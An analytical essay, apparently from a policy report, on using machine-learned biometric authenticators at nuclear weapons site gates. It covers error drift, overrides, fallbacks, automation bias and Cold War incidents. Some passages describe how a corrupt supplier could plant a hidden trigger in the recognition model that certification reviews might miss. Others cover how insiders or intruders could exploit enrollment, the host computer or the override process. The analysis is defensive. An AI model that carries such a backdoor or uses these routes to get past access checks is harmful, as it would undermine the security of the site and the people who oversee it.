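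A site can reduce the risk by controlling where its training images come from and training the model in a secure facility. It can also require a match from a second model that comes from a different supplier and was trained on different data, since that model is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. Inspecting the data by hand is much less practical when a model learns from hundreds of thousands of images.

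Suppliers may also refuse to let outsiders examine their products. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, a 2021 essay, describes a GAO audit that found Pentagon testers sometimes could not review weapon systems thoroughly because they lacked access to proprietary software.

Hong and colleagues write that new speech generators appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years. A site that rarely updates its detector will miss the newest fakes. But each update gives a corrupt supplier another chance to tamper with the model, and the site has to check that the new version still meets the Pentagon's certification requirements.

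### Stolen templates

A technician can change a stolen code but not her face or irises. If an enemy obtains a good image of her iris, the image may remain useful for as long as she works at the site, unless the site improves its liveness detection or stops using her iris for entry.

Engle recommends using encrypted templates that nobody can turn back into an image and storing them separately from identity information. If someone steals such a template, the site may be able to cancel it and make another from the same eye. But templates are harder to protect than passwords. A computer can store a password in scrambled form because the correct password always gives the same scrambled result. Two images of the same eye are never identical, so a protected template must still let the system measure how similar they are. Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from photographing the technician's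 face in the street.

The list of names could be more valuable than the templates, because it identifies people who can get close to nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues warn that data from phones and commercial brokers, combined with AI, already makes it easier to find nuclear personnel and target them for deception, harassment or extortion. An enemy who can blackmail a certified technician could make her use her own access instead of faking her face.

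### The computer that opens the gate

The model calculates a match score, but other software compares the score with the threshold and opens the gate. An attacker who controls the host computer can open the gate regardless of the score. Borja lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the main objectives of computer security, and an attack on the host could affect any of them. An intruder could steal templates, add his own to the list of certified staff, or shut the system down, which could delay a crew that has an authorized order.

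In 2018 GAO reported that testers using relatively simple tools had taken control of new US weapon systems and had mostly gone unnoticed. Poor password management and unencrypted communications were part of the reason. Borja writes that the auditors confirmed their study included nuclear weapon systems. They did not say which ones, and engineers may have fixed the flaws since. But AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws with much less human help than in 2018, so attackers probably need less skill and time. Defenders can use the same systems to look for flaws, although fixing them at a nuclear site may take longer than finding them.

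### Defenses against insiders and corrupt suppliers

Many attacks that work in a laboratory would be difficult to carry out at a nuclear weapons site. Guards would notice someone holding a photograph or screen up to the camera, and would probably notice a mask. They can also stop a person who keeps trying. An insider who manages enrollment could avoid these defenses by registering an accomplice under a certified person's name. The accomplice would show his own face, so neither the guards nor the liveness detector would see anything fake. To prevent this, a site could apply the two-person rule to enrollment and have staff elsewhere compare the enrollment list with personnel records. Guards would be even less likely to notice that a supplier had altered the authenticator's model.

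Isolation makes it much harder for outsiders to attack the host computer. The 2021 essay reports that many senior military leaders considered the cyber threat to NC3 fairly small because the system's old hardwired connections kept it largely separate from other networks. But it also warns that supposedly separate networks often have connections, and that careless people can carry malicious software across the gap. An insider could do so deliberately. A corrupt supplier needs no connection if the site installs the compromised part. Shaw and colleagues cite the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in 2024, after someone had put explosives in them through a commercial supply chain.

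Checking several biometric traits makes a successful fake less likely. If a site used two traits whose liveness checks accepted 3.3% and 1.7% of fakes, and the checks were independent, an attacker would get both fakes accepted about once in 1,800 attempts. Using two checks would also refuse more certified people, about 5.3% if the separate rates were 4.8% and 0.5%. But an insider who can replace one template can probably replace both, and malicious software on a shared host could approve any number of traits. Using separate suppliers and separate computers would make the checks more independent, but the site would have more equipment to maintain.

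Codes are the strongest of these defenses because a copy of someone's face contains no information about the code. They offer less protection against an insider, who may give his entry code to an accomplice. A corrupt supplier could also build a terminal that records what people type, so the keypad should not share a computer or a supplier with the camera. The lock on the weapon, called a PAL, is a further barrier because it does not depend on the gate's software and the gate's staff do not need to know its code. As long as that separation holds, an intruder who defeats the authenticator may reach a weapon and damage or steal it, but he still needs the PAL code to arm it.

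## Drift and unexplained rejections

An authenticator can start to fail without any attacker. Engineers measure its error rates on particular people, with particular cameras and lighting, and all of these change after a site installs the system. *Drift* is any such change that makes the measured rates inaccurate. It mainly threatens "always", because a technician's face can easily become less like her template, causing the system to reject her, while a stranger's face is unlikely to become more like it by accident.

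### Where drift comes from

Drift can be slow, as when staff age or lenses collect dust. It can also happen within a day, as when a technician sprains an ankle or puts on a respirator, or when maintenance staff replace a broken camera with a newer model. New recruits can change the error rates even if the equipment stays the same, because an algorithm may work less well for some groups, as Quinn and colleagues found for women.

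Researchers can avoid some of these changes in ways that a working site can't. Partway through data collection for *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, the researchers added a second model of camera. The paper uses images from only one model, because a change of camera could have distorted the apparent effect of time. A site that has to replace a broken camera may have to re-enroll its staff on the new one.

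### Measured aging in irises, faces and gait

Time seems to have little effect on iris recognition. The same study followed 276 children for up to eight and a half years, and wrongful refusals stayed below 0.5% throughout. With OpenIris, one of the two programs tested, scores worsened by half a standard deviation over eight years. Scores from the other program, VeriEye, also seemed to decline, but the researchers traced this to differences between children who enrolled at different ages.

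Pupil size mattered much more. The researchers compared the ratio of the pupil's radius to the iris's radius at enrollment and at later visits. A technician might enroll in a bright office with a ratio of 0.3 and arrive at a dark gate with a ratio of 0.6. The software stretches the image to compensate, but the iris does not deform evenly, so some mismatch remains. In one of the programs, differences in pupil size had effects as large as 3 to 3.5 standard deviations. The subjects were children, but earlier studies of adults also found that pupil size and image quality had more influence than the passage of time.

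Faces vary over both short and long periods. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, tested more than 400 volunteers at a German evaluation center over more than two and a half years. The volunteers' match scores fluctuated more from day to day than over the whole period. An earlier study of police mugshots, which Schulz and colleagues cite, covered longer intervals and found that accuracy fell measurably as the time between photographs grew. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) measures this drift as the number of bits in a person's face template that change per decade, and discusses periodic re-enrollment as a countermeasure.

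Re-enrollment every few years should deal with slow aging, but it helps little when a technician's appearance changes from one day to the next. A site could store several templates of each person, taken on different days, and accept a match with any of them, but each additional template would give a stranger another chance to match.

None of these studies measured gait. A sprain, a heavy pack or an icy path can change how someone walks within minutes, so gait may well be less stable than an iris. A trial of gait recognition should cover different seasons and the loads that staff carry.

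### How a small shift multiplies refusals

A lower match score does no harm until it comes close to the threshold. Schulz and colleagues cite a study that followed 15,597 people's fingerprints for up to 12 years. Match scores fell significantly, but accuracy remained stable as long as the images were good.

Suppose that genuine scores follow a normal curve with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.65. The number of standard deviations between the threshold and the average is:

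(0.65 − 0.80) ÷ 0.05 = −3

About 0.13% of a normal curve lies more than three standard deviations below its average, so the system wrongly refuses about 1 attempt in 740. If the average falls to 0.75, the threshold is two standard deviations below it, and the system wrongly refuses about 2.3% of attempts, or 1 in 44. A drop of about 6% in the average score therefore makes wrongful refusals about 17 times as common. Real scores seldom follow a normal curve this closely, since a few very poor images cause many of the errors, but refusals can still rise much faster than the average score falls.

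The simplest repair is to lower the threshold to 0.60, which brings wrongful refusals back to 0.13%. But if strangers' scores average 0.40 with the same standard deviation, this change would also make the system accept roughly 110 times as many strangers, up from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 32,000.

Researchers made this kind of adjustment in the iris study. OpenIris normally treats two scans as the same eye if at most 35% of the digits in their codes differ. Raising the limit to 42% cut wrongful refusals of children from 2.65% to 0.29%. The false match rate at the higher limit was 1 in 1,000, which met the researchers' target but would fail NIST's requirement for logging in to government services.

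### Noticing drift early

A site that waits for complaints will notice drift late. In the example, if 25 different people come through the gate after the average has fallen to 0.75, the system has a 56% chance of refusing none of them. But the standard error of their average score is only 0.05 ÷ √25 = 0.01. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 is five times that, so staff who plotted the daily average would probably see it at once.

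Operators would need several days of scores to be sure of drift, because faces vary so much from day to day. They should also include scores from people whom the system refused but a guard later identified. If they counted only successful entries, they would leave out the lowest scores and underestimate the drift.

An average can also hide a serious problem for a few people. If scores drift from 0.80 to 0.65 for one person in ten and stay the same for everyone else, the site's average falls by only 0.015, but the system refuses those people half the time. Failures in the iris study were similarly concentrated in 9.4% of the children, who had persistent difficulty giving a good image. Each person's scores are worth tracking separately, so that staff can re-enroll someone whose scores are falling before the gate refuses them.

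### Crisis conditions are rare in the data

Everyday records contain few examples of the conditions that matter most for the "always" requirement. During an alert, staff may arrive at night, out of breath and frightened, wearing masks and gloves. Darkness and emotion affect the pupils, a mask covers most of the face, and gloves prevent a fingerprint scan.

Research data often leave out difficult images too. Schulz and colleagues analyzed only the 2,476 of their 2,779 photo studio recordings that showed neutral faces without glasses. The iris researchers worked in classrooms with consistent lighting and excluded 97 images of very poor quality. These choices make sense for isolating the effect of time, but they mean the published figures mostly describe calm people in good conditions.

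An annual error rate can hide a much higher rate on days when staff wear protective gear. Suppose staff make the same number of attempts to enter every day and wear the gear on two days a year. The system wrongly refuses 0.13% of attempts on normal days and 30% on days with the gear. Its error rate for the year is only about 0.3%, which an inspector might find acceptable, but in a real emergency that required the gear, the rate would be 30%.

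A site can find this out only by running the system during realistic exercises. Even then, people who know that no missiles are coming may be less frightened than they would be in a war.

### One fault at many posts

If wrongful refusals at different posts are independent, a neighboring post can often do the job when one refuses. A shared cause removes this protection. Suppose any of ten posts can carry out a task, and each fails 2% of the time for its own reasons. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 100 quadrillion. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty software update stops every post, the chance that all ten fail rises to about 1 in 1,000, and adding an eleventh post would hardly change it.

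A software update can cause authorized people to be rejected at every post at once, because each post receives the same file. The new version might be tuned for brighter images, for example, and lower everyone's score. A central computer that stores all the templates creates a similar risk, as does a defect in a camera model that every site uses.

Sites can reduce the risk of every post failing at once by installing an update at a few posts first and keeping the previous version ready elsewhere. They can also buy from more than one supplier, although they would then have to certify and maintain two systems. Staggered updates do not help if the crisis itself causes the failures. For example, if every crew puts on masks in the same hour, a face-recognition system may refuse people at every post even though it is working as designed.

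### The update dilemma

A site can freeze the model so that testers know exactly what it contains, but a frozen model becomes out of date as people and equipment change. If the site updates the model instead, it has to determine whether the new version is as safe as the old one.

A system can adjust to drift by continuing to learn, but if it treats everyone it accepts as a correct example, it will also learn from its own mistakes. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, argues that a learning system becomes more reliable the more it interacts with its environment. His example is a program that learns to recognize cancer from images that experts have already labeled. A gate usually has no expert to label its samples. Suppose the system replaces a technician's template with an average of the old one and each newly accepted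 sample. After it wrongly accepts an intruder once, half of her template comes from him, which makes the system more likely to accept him again and to refuse her. To prevent this, a site can keep the original template, limit how far any new one may depart from it, and require two people to supervise each change.

If the site retrains the whole network, it needs a new template for every member of staff, because the new network may measure different features and its lists of numbers are generally not comparable with the old ones. Everyone has to enroll again unless the site has kept their images and can calculate the new templates from those. But a thief could steal the stored images, and they would be more useful to him than encrypted templates.

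A new model that wrongly refuses 10 of 1,000 staff instead of 20 is better on average, but some of those 10 may be people who never had a problem before. The site could run both models for a few weeks, with only the old one controlling the gate, and investigate every case in which they disagree.

### What Air Force rules require of software changes

The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) covers, among other things, components that contribute to a weapon system's security, which could plausibly include a learned authenticator. Its rules assume that people can read the software's code, so applying them to a trained model requires interpretation.

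Under the manual, the type of review depends partly on whether a person is involved. A component that is solely responsible for security, without any human interaction, should undergo a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which an independent team searches for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. A component that protects the weapon together with a person should undergo a lighter review, in which the reviewers assume that any defects are unintentional. A camera that advises a guard might therefore not be checked for sabotage, even though a corrupt supplier could plant a hidden trigger in it just as easily. The manual also lets the Air Force rely on another government agency's approval of a security system.

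Several of the rules fit a frozen model well. Only certified versions may go into operational use, and testers can compare the installed file with the certified one bit by bit to prove they are identical. A model that keeps learning is much harder to fit to the rules, which forbid software that can modify its own instructions. Such a model could arguably comply, since it changes its parameters rather than its instructions, but the manual counts external parameters and data files as software if they affect a weapon system's operation. After the first day of learning, the site would be running an uncertified version.

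For any software that needs either kind of review, the manual also prohibits continuous delivery, in which developers release updates as soon as automated tests pass. Developers may still use agile methods, which Falcone recommends, while they build a release. They can limit retesting to the parts a change might affect if the change leaves the nuclear functions alone, but retraining alters the part of an authenticator that makes the decision. The Department of the Air Force also requires approval of modifications that could affect the software in equipment it accepts without separate certification.

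Reviewers would have particular trouble with the rule that they evaluate the source code itself, which should be "intelligible and easily audited" even if a machine generated it. A neural network's program may be short and clear, but what the network has learned is in its parameters, which nobody can audit in this way. The manual's preferred way to look for unused code is to check that every statement runs during testing. A typical network runs the same statements for every face, so it could pass this check even if it contained a hidden trigger.

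In the final step of both reviews, reviewers should rebuild the software themselves and compare the result with what the developer delivered. This is another problem for a trained model, because a full rebuild would include repeating the training, and two runs often produce slightly different parameters even with the same data. Developers would need to control every source of randomness, or the Air Force would have to approve a deviation from the rule.

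Software that controls certain essential facility systems is exempt from the manual's safety criteria if it has been on sale for at least five years, "possibly as different versions or releases", and the site uses it as designed. If the Air Force put gates in this category, an established face-recognition product might qualify even if its supplier had retrained the model last month, although the product's age gives little assurance about a new model.

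These details may change. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met for three days to revise the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology. According to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, the work took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year.

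### What a refusal means

When a keypad rejects a code, the operator knows what is wrong and usually knows to re-enter the code or get the correct one. The Air Force manual requires nuclear weapon software to notify operators of incorrect entries. A face-recognition system can display a score of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.65, but this does not identify the problem. The person may be an impostor or an authorized user with a swollen eye or a bad template, or the lens may be dirty. An *opaque rejection* is a refusal for which the system gives no reason that an operator can check.

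At a gate where impostors are rare, most people the system refuses will be authorized to enter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask for entry is an impostor and that the system refuses every impostor. With a false rejection rate of 0.13%, about 7% of refusals would be correct, but if the rate drifts to 2.3%, as in the earlier example, only about 0.4% would be. Drift therefore makes each refusal weaker evidence of an intruder and gives guards more reason to assume that the machine is wrong.

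They could make that assumption when it is most dangerous. If intelligence reports suggest that someone is about to try to enter, the 1 in 10,000 figure no longer applies, and the same score deserves much more attention.

### What explanation methods can tell an operator

One common method for explaining a model's output produces a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the score. For a refused technician, the map might highlight the area around her left eye. A bruise, a smudge on the lens or a different person's eye could all produce that result, so the guard still would not know whether to let her in. Another method looks for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, but the answer "if the left eye had looked more like the template" would not tell the guard why it looked different.

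Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning can give a statistical explanation of its conclusions, based on correlations, but cannot give a causal one without other techniques. A guard deciding whether a rejected person is injured or an impostor needs to know what caused the rejection.

Measures of image quality are more useful in the short time available. VeriEye's quality score, for instance, combines the sharpness of the image, the contrast at the edge of the pupil, how much of the iris the eyelids and lashes cover, and whether the person is looking at the camera. If the gate displayed these measurements separately, the operator could see that the image was blurred and take another. Good quality would rule out some innocent causes of a rejection, but an impostor's image can also be poor, for example because of a blink, so poor quality would not clear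 the person.

Staff can narrow down the cause by cleaning the lens and asking a colleague whom the system normally accepts to try the same camera. If it refuses the colleague too, the camera or the software is probably at fault. If each certified person normally has a 1% chance of refusal and refusals are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only once in a million times, so a shared cause would be far more likely. If the camera accepts the colleague, the person who was refused can try another gate. A second refusal there suggests a problem with the person or the template, and a guard can then compare the person's face with the enrollment photograph.

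All this takes a few minutes and requires no understanding of the model. It is also safer than showing the person at the gate a detailed explanation, which an impostor could use to improve the next attempt. Only the guard should see the results.

### The override dilemma

Even with a good diagnosis, someone has to decide what happens if the system keeps rejecting a person who appears to be genuine. If nobody can override it, the system can in effect veto a lawful order, a power that even the President's advisers don't have.

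The Air Force's safety reviews would not necessarily prevent an authenticator from rejecting authorized people. When an arming or launch signal fails to get through, the Department of the Air Force treats that as a reliability problem and generally not as a safety problem. By that reasoning, an authenticator that rejected everyone could be considered safe, so reviewers would need to test separately whether authorized people can get in.

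An easy override creates the opposite problem. If *a* is the chance that the authenticator accepts an intruder and *q* the chance that he gets past the override after a refusal, then:

Chance of entry = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

With *a* at 1 in 10,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the intruder has about a 1.01% chance of success. If engineers improved the authenticator so that *a* fell to 1 in a million, his chance would still be about 1%. An attacker who knows this will concentrate on the override instead of the camera.

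Drift makes the override a better target for intruders. At a gate with 200 entries a day, a false rejection rate of 0.13% produces about two wrongful refusals a week. If drift raises the rate to 2.3%, there will be four or five a day. Guards who grant an override every few hours will come to see it as routine, and an intruder's request will look like all the others. Managers should therefore respond to a sudden increase in overrides by inspecting the system, not by making overrides easier.

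The reason for entry also matters. The manual gives priority to commands that make a weapon safe, and an operator must be able to withdraw consent to the weapon's use with a single action. Delaying a technician who is responding to a fire or a damaged weapon is dangerous, which is an argument for a faster override in accidents than for other work. But an intruder could start a fire or falsely report one, so guards would have to confirm the emergency and escort anyone they let in.

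### Choosing a fallback

A *fallback* is another way for people to gain access when the authenticator fails or rejects them. Lin's conditions for less risky uses of AI offer some guidance on choosing one. People should be able to work competently without the AI, they should have time to review its output, and the remedy for a serious failure should not depend on the system that failed. The four main candidates meet these conditions to different degrees.

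| Fallback | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second trait | An injury or a dirty sensor affects only one trait | Stress, clothing or a shared computer can affect both |
| Code | The camera, the lighting or the model is at fault | A thief can use it, and staff can forget it |
| Second officer | The refused person is someone the officer knows | The officer may be an accomplice or acting under threat |
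| Higher command | Local staff disagree or are themselves under suspicion | It needs time and a secure connection |

Checking a second biometric trait is quick, but it is the least independent of the four options. A fingerprint scanner may be a good substitute for an iris camera at a dark gate, but not when staff are wearing gloves. If both devices send data to the same computer, a faulty update may disable them both.

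A code avoids these problems because it does not depend on anyone's appearance. But if the code alone grants entry after a refusal, a thief who has stolen it can fail the face check on purpose and then type it in. The fallback code should therefore at least differ from any code staff use for normal entry, and it should work only once.

A second officer can take account of circumstances that the model was never trained on. He may have seen the technician burn her face that morning, or worked with her for years. The officer who vouches for her should come from outside the pair required by the two-person rule, even though her partner is the obvious choice. Otherwise, a certified officer could bring in an uncertified accomplice and override the authenticator's rejection by vouching for the accomplice.

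Higher command is hardest for local conspirators to influence, and it can check its own records to see whether the person is still certified. But reaching it depends on communications that an enemy may attack, and a crew with minutes to carry out an order may not get an answer in time. The caller also has to prove his identity, preferably with a code, since a familiar voice is no longer good evidence.

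For a gate at a storage site on a normal day, a single-use code together with an officer from outside the pair seems the best combination. Neither depends on the camera or its software, and an intruder would have to steal the code and also deceive or recruit the officer. If the code and the officer disagree, there is usually time to call higher command. There may not be time during an alert, so commanders need to decide in advance whether the code and the officer are sufficient then. Staff also need to practice with the authenticator switched off, to find out whether they can still run the gate, and with everybody in protective gear, to collect the scores that routine entries don't provide.

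## What a human check adds, and where it fails

An officer who vouches for a refused technician may have seen her burn her face that morning, a fact that no camera at the gate recorded. The argument for human control over access relies on knowledge of this kind. It has four premises:

- Some access decisions depend on facts outside the sensor data.
- People can notice those facts.
- They will have the time and the authority to act on them.
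- Someone must answer for the result.

Each premise can fail separately. A guard may smell alcohol on a colonel's breath and still wave him through. The usual official phrase, *human in the loop*, means only that a person must decide before a critical action can proceed, so a guard who presses a button whenever a green light comes on meets the definition even if he notices nothing.

### Arkhipov, Petrov and the 1979 training tape

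Supporters of human control often cite three Cold War incidents. All three concern the use of weapons or the warning of an attack, and none required anyone to verify a person's identity. They are still useful evidence on whether people notice what sensors miss, and what allows them to act on it.

On the submarine B-59 in 1962, the captain reportedly needed Vasily Arkhipov's agreement to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov refused. If Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, had not happened to be on board, the captain would have needed only the political officer's agreement. The main witness, signals officer Vadim Orlov, gave a less dramatic account, in which the captain still did not decide alone. He controlled his anger, consulted both men and decided to surface.

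The human check in Stanislav Petrov's case relied largely on his own insight. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning center when satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

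Petrov's expectation about the size of an attack was not in the satellite data, although a programmer who thought of it could have written it into the software. Petrov later put his odds of being right at fifty-fifty. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have used up several of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had to respond.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defense command displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live system. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack. A realistic tape produces the same data as a real attack, so only someone who looks beyond the data can recognize the error.

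Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that these had detected nothing, and decided within about six minutes that no response was needed. They relied on a second set of sensor data, which a computer connected to the same stations could also use. But somebody first had to consider that the display itself might be wrong.

Similarly, if the camera at a gate accepts a technician who is not on the night's work schedule, the guard can call her unit. We cannot infer from the incidents how often guards would succeed, because people remember such incidents for their good outcomes and nobody has counted how often someone has overruled a correct machine. An attack warning is also rare and frightening enough to make people think hard, while a guard may see the camera accept 200 people a day.

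### Duress and unfitness

The clearest examples of facts that sensor data miss involve people whom the system identifies correctly. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland took hostages from the families of two Northern Bank officials and ordered the men to go to work in Belfast as usual. They did, and that evening the gang left with about £26.5 million. A perfect face-recognition system would have accepted both men. Two-person control might not have helped either, since the gang had coerced two people.

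An officer at a weapons site could face the same threat. The usual defense is a duress signal, a word or code that sounds ordinary to an attacker but alerts the guards. It works only if the officer dares to use it, and someone whose children are hostages may not. Software trained to detect fear on camera would be a poor substitute, because coercion is so rare that nearly all the alarms would be false, as with staff screening. Almost everyone may also look frightened during an alert.

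A colleague has a better chance because he can ask questions. If an officer turns up on her day off and gives an odd reason, he can ask who sent her and check the answer. The attackers can prepare her for some questions but probably not for everything someone who works with her every day might ask.

Unfitness can be harder to notice. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A doctor had declared him unfit for work, but he had hidden this from the airline. The captain had flown with him earlier that morning and still left him alone at the controls. The captain might have saved the aircraft, but he could not get through the cockpit door, which had been reinforced to keep hijackers out.

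Guards are likely to notice drunkenness, exhaustion or open distress, but much less likely to notice a plan that someone is determined to hide. They need to be close to the person to notice even the visible signs. A guard who watches several gates on a screen in another building can't smell alcohol and may never hear the person speak, so a site that uses cameras to employ fewer guards loses much of what the guards could notice.

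Some facts outside the sensor data can be checked without a human observer. For example, an up-to-date access list is more reliable than a guard's memory for checking who is still certified.

### Several missed checks at Minot

The two-person rule and other nuclear procedures assume that one person will catch another's mistake. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber took off the next morning, and nobody discovered the mistake until about 36 hours after the missiles were removed from storage.

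Air Force investigators found that several checks had failed in succession. Crews in the storage area did not properly inspect the missiles before moving them, and the team that collected them did not verify what they carried. The munitions control center did not look up the missiles' status in its records. Before take-off, a member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. Munitions staff at Barksdale finally noticed the live warheads.

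Suppose a procedure has five checks and each misses a mistake 1 time in 10. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that on 1 occasion in 100 everybody starts with the same false belief, for example because they have all seen the same outdated schedule. On those occasions each check misses the mistake 90% of the time. On all other occasions each misses it about 9.2% of the time, so the average for each check is still 1 in 10. The chance that all five miss is then:

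0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.092⁵ ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170

The procedure is now almost 600 times less reliable, but an inspector who measured each check separately would find the same error rate as before.

Something like this seems to have happened at Minot. Planners had replaced one rack of missiles with another, but the crews did not work from the corrected list. Each group could also assume that an earlier group had checked the missiles. The crews were identifying weapons rather than people, but a guard who assumes that the camera has already checked a face is in much the same position. The control center's records could have revealed the error, but nobody consulted them, so the incident is not a simple argument for machines either.

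### Matching a face after seeing the machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to report an event, volunteers with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one.

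*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person would help catch a computer's errors. Two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the computer did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. This weakens the case for relying on the two-person rule to catch an authenticator's errors, because both people see the same signal from it.

People find it difficult to match faces even when no machine is involved. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs of somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. They did no better than students, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

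In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale.

The volunteers with labels could still tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones just as well, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. A guard with the same bias would look at the face as carefully as before but would be more lenient after a green light. This would make him more lenient with impostors, because the ones who reach him are those the camera has wrongly accepted. The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, so a second guard should form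 his own opinion before hearing the first guard's.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments on whether people can correct a good system's mistakes. Volunteers compared pairs of faces after seeing verdicts from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The verdicts made them more accurate, but they consistently did worse than the system would have done alone. They overruled many correct verdicts and left many errors uncorrected, even when the researchers placed those errors on pairs that more than 89% of people normally judge correctly.

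Suppose a system judges 1,000 pairs and gets 950 right. A reviewer then corrects 20 of its 50 errors but overrules 40 of its correct verdicts, leaving 930 right. A weapons site might still prefer this outcome if the 20 corrections kept out impostors and the 40 mistakes only delayed technicians. The experiments measured accuracy and counted both kinds of error equally, so they do not show whether human review is worth having at a gate.

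Real impostors would also be much rarer than in these tests, and a guard may go years without meeting one. In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people missed a larger share of mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs showed different people than when half did. Letting people correct their answers or look again did not solve the problem. Sending testers to the gate with someone else's badge could keep guards alert, as long as the tests are frequent enough for guards to expect them.

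Guards at a small site have an important advantage over the people in most of these experiments because they know many of the faces. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) found that people who knew the person in a security video recognized him very well, while strangers, including police officers, did badly. A guard who has worked with a technician for years may catch an impostor whom a passport officer would miss. A guard who arrived last week or a remote operator responsible for many sites doesn't have this advantage.

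### Combining separate judgments

People and machines can do better together when each judges the face separately. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They asked 184 people, including 57 professional face examiners, to rate 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the probability that a pair showing the same person receives a higher rating than a pair showing different people, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

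The median score was 0.93 for the examiners and 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the median rose to 1.0, which was higher than for two examiners together. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, so its mistakes could not influence their judgments.

Even a perfect score on 20 pairs cannot show that a combination would meet the standards of a weapons area, where a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. The examiners also had far more time than a guard has at a gate. But a guard can easily apply the principle by comparing the person with the enrollment photograph and recording his own judgment before he sees the camera's result. If the two disagree, a supervisor can investigate.

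Whether the guard checks the person before or after seeing the camera's verdict could make a large difference. If the camera accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors and a guard judging independently misses 14% of them, both will accept about 1 in 71,000. If seeing the camera's verdict first makes the guard miss half of them, both will accept 1 in 20,000. The real rates would probably be higher, because an impostor who looks enough like the technician to pass the camera check is also more likely to fool the guard.

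*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Pairing the two tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

This suggests giving the guard different work from the camera. A good face-matching system will probably compare unfamiliar faces more accurately than he can, so asking him to confirm its result adds little. He is more useful if he has to check whether the person is sober, has a reason to be there, and seems to be acting freely. He can do this without using the match score, so he has no reason to copy an error in it.

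### Time, authority and blame

On a normal day a guard has time for a short conversation with each person. Suppose 60 people arrive at one gate during an alert. Spending 30 seconds on each would take half an hour, while spending five seconds on each would take five minutes. Commanders will be under pressure to choose the shorter check, which is barely long enough to glance at a face and a green light. The human check is therefore likely to disappear in the conditions its supporters worry about most.

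Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects automation bias to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress of a crisis. This is the judgment of the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, not an experimental result. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe a slower process, in which people who use a system constantly come to trust it and eventually hand responsibility over to it. They link this kind of trust to friendly-fire losses involving Patriot missiles in Iraq and advise designers to assume that any partial handover will become complete.

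Guards can also lose the authority to act on their doubts. A guard needs permission to stop somebody of higher rank, and he needs to know that he won't suffer for it if he is wrong. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm. A site can help by having different rules for the two ways a guard and a camera can disagree. Stopping someone the camera has accepted usually causes only a delay, so one guard should be able to do it without giving proof. Admitting someone the camera has refused raises the override dilemma and should require more than one person.

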